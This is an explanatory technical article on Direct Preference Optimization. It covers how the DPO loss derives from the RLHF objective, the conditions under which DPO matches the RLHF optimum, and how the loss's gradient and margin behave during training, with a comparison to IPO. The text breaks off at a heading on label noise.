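# Direct Preference Optimization: how the objective works and what it changes during training

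## What is Direct Preference Optimization, and what did it replace?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) presented the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT and other early assistants. RLHF trains a second model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model or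 reinforcement learning.

### How a language model gives a response its probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

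With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always sum to one, so a token can gain probability only if other tokens lose it.

To write a response, the model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it samples a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

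$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the reinforcement-learning name for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Products like this shrink fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of roughly $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Practitioners work with the log-probability instead, which is the sum of the tokens' logarithms and here equals about −45. Even an excellent long answer has a tiny probability, so the raw figure means little on its own. Comparisons between models, or between responses, carry the information.

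Training changes the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the logits. A loss function measures the model's error on some examples as one number, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is the negative log-probability of an example response, so a small enough step makes that response more likely. Suppose the first of the three toy tokens is the right one and a step of size one acts directly on the logits. The logits become about 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, and the first token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

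In practice, each training step changes the model's weights, which produce the logits for every prompt and response. A step computed from one response therefore also changes the probabilities of many responses outside the training batch, which causes much of DPO's odd behavior.

### The pipeline DPO was meant to simplify

RLHF begins with SFT on high-quality responses, which produces a model that can follow instructions. The developers then sample two responses to each prompt from this SFT model and ask people which they prefer. The preferred response is called "chosen" ($y_w$) and the other "rejected" ($y_l$). Rafailov and colleagues note that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

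Next comes the explicit reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score $r(x, y)$. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top that produces a single number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the popular rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

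If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a three-point lead, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it can fail. For example, no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

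The last stage trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the subscript stands for its weights) to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the frozen SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the coefficient β sets the price of that distance. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

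Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly, because the policy samples discrete tokens and a derivative does not pass through a random choice among tokens. Developers turned to reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which generates responses, scores them, makes the better-scoring ones more likely, and repeats. As Liu and colleagues note, PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. A standard run therefore uses four networks (policy, reference, reward model and critic) and spends much of its time generating text.

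### What DPO removes and what it still needs

DPO takes the same kind of preference pairs and trains the policy on them with a single loss. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability that the policy gives a response to the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) - (\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\,\big]\Big)$$

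Each difference in round brackets is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. The quantity in square brackets is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that the implicit reward, which is β times a log-ratio, replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues derived this substitution from the RLHF objective.

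DPO combines reward modeling and reinforcement learning into one supervised-style loss, as researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. This removes the separate reward model and the critic. In the original version of DPO, the policy also generates no text during training and only computes probabilities for existing responses.

DPO keeps the rest of the pipeline. It still needs preference pairs with human or automated labels, a capable starting model, usually one that has gone through SFT, and a reference model. Because the reference never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities on the dataset once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert. When the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that generated them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses and using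 the result as the reference, so that it at least resembles the source of the data.

The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and it matched or improved response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue. The models were small and the tasks fairly narrow by later standards, but the results were enough to make people try DPO.

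### Offline, online, on-policy, off-policy

Writers often blur two distinctions that recur in the literature on DPO: when the preference data are created, and which model wrote the responses.

Training is offline when the pairs exist before it starts and do not change, as when a team downloads 100,000 labeled pairs and trains on them once. This is the original method, and people called it simply DPO until alternatives appeared. Training is online when the model keeps supplying new responses as it learns. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, describes a typical version. For each prompt in a batch, the current 8-billion-parameter model writes 12 responses, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair for the next DPO update. The updated model then writes the responses for the next batch.

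Iterative training falls between using a fixed dataset and generating new data continuously, because the data change only between rounds. In each round, a team might sample 50,000 pairs of responses from its model, label them, and run DPO to the end, then repeat the procedure with the improved model.

A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, as when a model answers a question about bicycle repair twice and then trains on a comparison of the two answers. Responses from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model are off-policy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO data for the Olmo 3 models include 125,000 off-policy pairs, in which Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from another developer, wrote the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

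Offline data can be on-policy at the start of training. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses in every pair come from the reference model, which is also the starting point of training, so the data are on-policy at the first gradient step. After training updates the policy, the same responses come from an earlier version of the model, because the dataset is fixed. Some experiments described as "offline" use data of this kind and others use text from unrelated models, so the term alone gives little indication of how far the data are from the policy.

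### From 2023 to current practice

DPO arrived when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF outside the large companies, and most openly released "aligned" models had received only SFT. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert recalls that adoption was delayed by some months while people worked out suitable data and settings, above all surprisingly low learning rates. Adoption began with Zephyr-β in October 2023, and Tülu 2 followed that fall. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 later used DPO or a variant of it. UltraFeedback, an early open dataset of preferences labeled by AI, helped by letting small teams train without hiring annotators.

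SLiC-HF trained on preferences without reinforcement learning before DPO did, but it never became popular. Lambert attributes this to a mixture of luck and effectiveness. Researchers later produced dozens of modified DPO losses, but Lambert thinks the choice among them matters far less than the starting model and the data.

The rise of reasoning models, whose developers rely mainly on reinforcement learning, has since changed DPO's role. Developers' reports from late 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use DPO and at what stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts it between SFT and reinforcement learning, and presents it more as a way to gain capability that SFT alone cannot supply than as a way to match human taste. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a short DPO run between distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) has no separate SFT stage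 and uses two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, first a broad one and then one for research agents.

Other developers run DPO late and online. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses it after reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning models' conversation, with a reward model scoring each response after the written reasoning is removed. Xu and colleagues also use it after reinforcement learning. Online DPO alone was enough for their 8-billion-parameter model, but it made the 70-billion-parameter model give short, brittle answers, so they ran offline DPO on that model first. The larger model's average on their development benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 61.2% over the two DPO stages. The online stage used 144 computing nodes, including 16 for the judge. Online DPO therefore loses part of DPO's original saving, because it puts text generation and a scoring model back in the training loop.

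Some recent pipelines have no DPO stage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from a teacher's probabilities on the model's own outputs. It calls this the standard paradigm. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists eight stages, ending with RLHF, the procedure DPO was meant to replace. Lambert thinks most large labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits these reports reasonably well. DPO is now an optional stage, common in open recipes but rarely the main source of a model's abilities.

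DPO can also make a model worse even when training looks normal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an example in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The first DPO run converged normally, but the model scored lower on benchmarks afterward. The same recipe didn't lower a conventional model's scores. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, whose settings suited much higher learning rates. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

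The DPO loss takes four lines of code to implement. It falls whenever the probability ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. The chosen response's probability does not have to rise, so the loss can fall while that response becomes less likely and a response outside the preference data becomes more likely.

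## How does the DPO loss follow from reward maximization?

The DPO loss follows from the existing RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that maximizes this objective. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model, which gave a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the preference data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert divides the derivation into the same two steps. He first derives the best policy for a given reward, a result that predates DPO, and then shows how to get from preference pairs to that policy, which is the new idea in DPO.

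### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose for now that every response $y$ has a known reward $r(x,y)$. For this prompt, the RLHF objective, written out as sums, is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Both sums run over all possible responses. The first is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$.

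In a toy example of this trade-off, the only possible responses are A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. A policy that matches the reference has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The best policy is between these two.

To find it, note that $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$. This allows both sums to go under one logarithm:

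$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{u(y)}, \qquad u(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms in the denominator don't sum to one over all responses. Their sum is the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing each term by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$:

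$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The partition function depends on the reward, the reference model and β, but not on $\pi$, so changing the policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescaled to sum to one.

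| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 2.793$, and the objective at the optimum is log 2.793 ≈ 1.027, higher than both 0.7 and 0.39.

Response B's probability drops from 0.300 to 0.292, although its reward of 1 is higher than A's and above the reference model's average of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.027 here. The exact RLHF optimum can therefore make a response less likely even when annotators usually prefer it to the alternative they saw.

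Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a real language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens, and $Z(x)$ has a term for each. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation. The second half of the derivation eliminates $Z(x)$.

### From the reward to a loss on the policy

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

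$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, written $\hat r^*(x,y)$. In the example, where β = 1, it is the last column of the table. Each implicit reward is 1.027 below the true one because it omits $\beta \log Z$. But the differences between rewards are the same, with B 1 point above A and C 1 point above B.

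Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one gives

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[\hat r^*(x,y_w) + \beta \log Z(x)\big] - \big[\hat r^*(x,y_l) + \beta \log Z(x)\big] = \hat r^*(x,y_w) - \hat r^*(x,y_l)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Comparing answers to two different prompts would leave two different partition functions.

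The Bradley–Terry model puts this difference through the logistic function σ to get the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_w) - \hat r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

The true rewards give a probability of σ(2 − 0) ≈ 0.881 that C is preferred to A. The implicit rewards give the same probability, σ(0.973 + 1.027) ≈ 0.881.

Up to here $\pi^*$ has been the optimum for a reward that nobody can observe. The last step is statistical. It replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and looks for the weights θ that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Let $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ be the implicit reward with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Maximizing a probability is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, so each recorded pair contributes

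$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss for one pair, as given earlier, and training minimizes its average over the dataset.

It may not be obvious why minimizing this loss should lead back to $\pi^*$. Suppose annotators compare C with A many times and choose C in 88.1% of cases. Let $m$ be the difference in implicit reward between C and A. The average loss on these comparisons is

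$$-0.881 \log \sigma(m) - 0.119 \log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss equals 0.432 at $m = 1$, 0.365 at $m = 2$ and 0.406 at $m = 3$. The minimum is at $m = 2$, where the predicted share of votes for C matches the actual share. The 11.9% of votes for A keep $m$ from growing further. In general, the best possible prediction for a pair is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the true probability of preferring the first response (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*).

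Comparisons of B with A likewise fix their difference at 1. The only probabilities that have both differences and sum to one are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The policy reaches these values without anyone supplying the rewards or calculating $Z$. The language model's softmax keeps the probabilities normalized, which was the only purpose of the partition function.

The same cancellation occurs when annotators rank several responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response of all, then of the best of the rest, and so on. In the example, the order C, B, A has a probability of about 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49 with either the true or the implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding loss, though pairs remain the usual form of the data.

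### Equivalent rewards and what Theorem 1 proves

Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example multiplies both $Z$ and every term $e^{r}$ by $e^{10}$. The factors cancel, so the optimal policy stays the same. The predicted choices don't change either, since they depend only on differences between rewards.

The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, such as 5 points for every answer to a cooking question and −3 for every answer to a tax question. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities, so comparisons can't distinguish between them. They also prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, so there is no need to distinguish between them. But adding half a point to every answer with a bulleted list would change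 both the predicted preferences and the policy, because that bonus depends on the response.

Implicit rewards are therefore comparable only within a prompt. An implicit reward of 0.973 for C doesn't mean it is a better answer than a response to another prompt with an implicit reward of 0.5, because the missing $\beta \log Z(x)$ may be larger for the second prompt. Explicit reward models trained on comparisons have the same limitation. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that training on Bradley–Terry comparisons can recover at most the true reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt.

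Theorem 1 of the original DPO paper concerns these classes of equivalent rewards. It assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Under these assumptions, every class contains a reward of the form

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof is short. Take any reward in the class, find its optimal policy, and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the rearrangement above it has the required form. In the example, this turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

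Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one reward of the DPO form. If a class had two, the probabilities under their policies would differ by the same factor for every response to a given prompt. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be one, and the two rewards are the same. The DPO form therefore selects the member of the class whose partition function equals 1.

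This result is the basis for the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". It means that a reward written as a log-ratio can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could produce, even though the form looks restrictive.

However, the "some policy" in the theorem can be any assignment of probabilities to responses, and a network with a fixed number of weights can express only some of these assignments. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, stress that the derivation relies on a tabular policy, one with a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. The appendix to the DPO paper states this assumption as "a general non-parametric policy class". The theorem also covers only which rewards a policy can represent. It doesn't show that people's preferences come from a reward,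 that a given dataset determines that reward, or that gradient descent will find the matching policy.

### When the minimum of the loss is the RLHF optimum

Under the right conditions, the two methods have exactly the same solution. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for a sufficiently expressive model trained perfectly on the true preference probabilities. Both optima then satisfy

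$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y_w$. For C and A, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 7.39 ≈ 2.96, which matches 0.529/0.179. "RLHF optimum" here means the best policy for the reward that generated the preferences. An actual PPO run, with a learned reward model and limited training, may miss it too.

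Theoretical work on DPO usually states the assumptions it needs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), for example, lists identifiability, realizability, coverage and a unique minimum, in addition to Bradley–Terry preferences.

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This rules out cyclic preferences, and also consistent rankings in which the strengths of preference don't add up.
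2. The comparisons identify all the reward differences that matter. This rules out datasets that leave some response unconnected to the others.
3. The model can express the optimal policy. This rules out networks whose weights tie together probabilities that ought to move separately.
4. Training reaches the minimum. This rules out stopping early, and it rules out data for which the loss has no minimum at any finite margin.

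Wills and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of preference to sum to zero around any three responses. Suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time, and C to B 73% of the time. Under the model, they must then prefer C to A 88% of the time. If they prefer C to A only 73% of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but no scores reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts about 66% for the first two and 80% for the third, instead of 73% for each. A larger network doesn't help, because each response still gets a single score.

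Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the condition holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The reward is then the log of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for a response. If the two Qwen models behind the Olmo 3 pairs wrote independently, the Bradley–Terry model fits those pairs exactly, but the reward measures how much more typical a response is of the larger model than of the smaller one. That may be a good stand-in for quality, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. By contrast, Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for pairs in which someone edited the rejected response to make the chosen one.

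As for the second condition, suppose annotators compare only A and B. The loss then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at about 1.63 but doesn't constrain C's probability. The optimal policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) minimizes the loss, but so does (0.376, 0.614, 0.010), which gives the best answer, C, only 1% of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that, in general, more than one policy minimizes the DPO loss when the data omit some responses. Annotators don't have to compare every pair, though. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough, because in the Bradley–Terry model those two reward differences add up to the difference between A and C.

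Real preference data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the network has to generalize to the rest. Song and colleagues describe the equivalence of DPO and RLHF as "folklore" that often rests on the unrealistic assumption that the implicit reward is correct for every prompt and response. Supervised learning can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

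The third condition fails in the example if the model has a single adjustable weight that raises B and C by the same factor. Such a model can put both above A, but it can't put C one point above B. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the model can express the true reward, minimizing the loss on unlimited data gives the RLHF policy. If it can't, DPO finds the closest fit, which depends on how often each pair appears in the data. They expect that models normally can't express the true reward, since a model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and response.

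Some theory addresses whether training reaches the minimum. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves convergence bounds for gradient descent on the DPO loss when the policy is log-linear, meaning its logits are weighted sums of fixed features. Transformers aren't log-linear, so the bounds don't directly apply to them.

A more basic problem is that many datasets have only one label per pair. If C wins every recorded comparison with A, the observed log-odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The derivation's finite optimum depends on having some votes for A as well as for C, and a single label can't provide both, although similar pairs with opposite labels can have a comparable effect.

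Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response. If the reference probabilities in the example were 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, the optimal policy would still make A about three times as likely as B, despite B's higher reward. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases.

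The argument doesn't establish a separate condition. According to the paper's appendix, substituting the policy for the reward is valid either way. The claimed gap comes from treating the DPO loss as pushing the margin up without limit, which happens when every label for a pair goes the same way. If annotators choose B over A 73% of the time, as the rewards imply, the loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, where the policy still gives A a higher probability than B. The disagreement is therefore about one-sided labels, which the fourth condition already covers.

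Their measurements still show that a policy can match the RLHF optimum exactly and often give the rejected response the higher probability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimate that the optimal policy would fail to favor the chosen response in 45.5% of the preference pairs they examined. The rewards shifted the log-probability gap between the two responses by only 0.20 on average, while the gaps under the reference model had a standard deviation of about 47. Reward scores on a wider scale, or a smaller β, would lower that percentage.

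## What does the loss ask for at each training step?

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the minimum of the DPO loss. A training run takes a limited number of gradient steps and may stop far from that minimum, so the trained model depends on how each step changes it.

### Two directions and a weight

For one preference pair, let $m$ be the margin, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

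$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_w)$ is the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, which is also the direction of an SFT step on that response. The term $-\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_l)$ is the direction that lowers the rejected response's log-probability fastest, the opposite of an SFT step on that response. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplies both terms, and the reference model affects the step only through this factor because its log-probabilities don't depend on $\theta$.

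The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that annotators would have picked the rejected response. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.27 at a margin of 10, 0.12 at 20 and 0.007 at 50. If updates for other pairs have moved the margin to −20, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as weighting each example by how wrongly the implicit reward orders the two responses. The appendix to their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, but the formula in the main text is correct.

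In the earlier example with three responses, suppose that annotators preferred C to A, that β = 1, and that a step of size one acts directly on the logits. The step adds 0.5 to C's logit and subtracts 0.5 from A's. C's probability rises from 0.200 to 0.353, and A's falls from 0.500 to 0.325. The margin is now 1 and the weight is 0.27, so the next step changes these two logits by only 0.27 each.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate. Their evidence comes from unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one without ever scaling down the updates. They print two Reddit post summaries from the model trained this way, and both are mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They say the baseline generally produced meaningless responses in summarization and dialogue, and they attribute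 this to the unconstrained lowering of the rejected response's likelihood.

A constant weight doesn't always have this effect. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) divides the DPO loss by β and lets β go to zero, which fixes every pair's weight at 0.5. Models trained this way still learned the preferences, though less stably than with any positive β. The step has the same direction as in full-strength unlikelihood training, so the different outcome probably comes from the step size, the length of training or other details of the setup. The shrinking weight is a useful safeguard, but two printed samples aren't enough evidence that DPO needs it.

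### The loss depends only on the margin

Suppose β = 0.1 and consider two ways in which training could change the log-probabilities of a pair.

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −20 | −30 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become about 485 million times less likely, yet the loss and the weight (0.27) are the same as in the row above. The loss on one pair constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, whereas the RLHF optimum sets each response's log-ratio separately. Whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely depends on the network and the data, and in practice it often becomes less likely.

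### Why the margin has no finite optimum

If a pair always carries the same label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.127 at a margin of 20 and 0.007 at 50, and it never reaches zero. The margin's growth slows only because the pair's gradient weight shrinks.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculate how fast the margin grows. The three Amazon researchers make strong simplifying assumptions. Each prompt has only two possible responses, training adjusts their logits directly, and it proceeds in infinitely small steps on the full dataset. The margin then follows

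$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

where the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. Substituting $u = e^{\beta m}$ turns this into $du/dt = \beta^2 u/(1+u)$. Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is

$$u + \log u = \beta^2 t + 1$$

For large $t$ the margin is roughly $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$, which grows without bound but more and more slowly. With β = 0.1, the margin reaches 10 after 272 units of time, 20 after 839 and 50 after about 15,200.

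In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 math problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. In six other models it grew to between 204 and 629. The margin also depended heavily on the order of the training data, and four runs that differed only in their random seed had margins from 152 to 2,219 after 1,000 steps.

These results support the prediction that the margin keeps growing, but the formula for a single pair can't explain a margin of 1,540. The weight at that margin is about $10^{-67}$, so the pair's own gradient would have become negligible long before. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the finite size of real steps and to interference between pairs. Their optimizer, AdamW, may also contribute, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which partly offsets their decline.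 A large margin also doesn't show that a model is good, since the correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Azar and colleagues proposed a loss with a finite target, called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, they began with a more general objective than RLHF's:

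$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from a fixed source of responses, and $p^*$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. The function $\Psi$ determines how much the objective increases as that probability rises.

Suppose $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so this choice gives the RLHF objective. But if a response wins every comparison, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite value of β can keep the policy close to the reference model.

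IPO uses the identity function instead, so that a response is worth its probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. For one pair, the resulting loss is

$$\big(\beta m - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

The IPO loss is lowest at a margin of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when β = 0.1. Above that target, the gradient reverses and training lowers the margin. The loss doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. In a synthetic bandit problem, where the policy chooses among a few fixed options, Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit where IPO did not.

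IPO's margins stayed small in all seven models that Xu and colleagues tested, ending near 5 in the main model and between 0.5 and 7.2 in the other six. When the researchers varied β to set targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, the measured margins were 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9. So IPO does limit the margin, but only approximately to the target. This limit didn't make the models better at following instructions. On three models, IPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than DPO on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check.

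### Label noise

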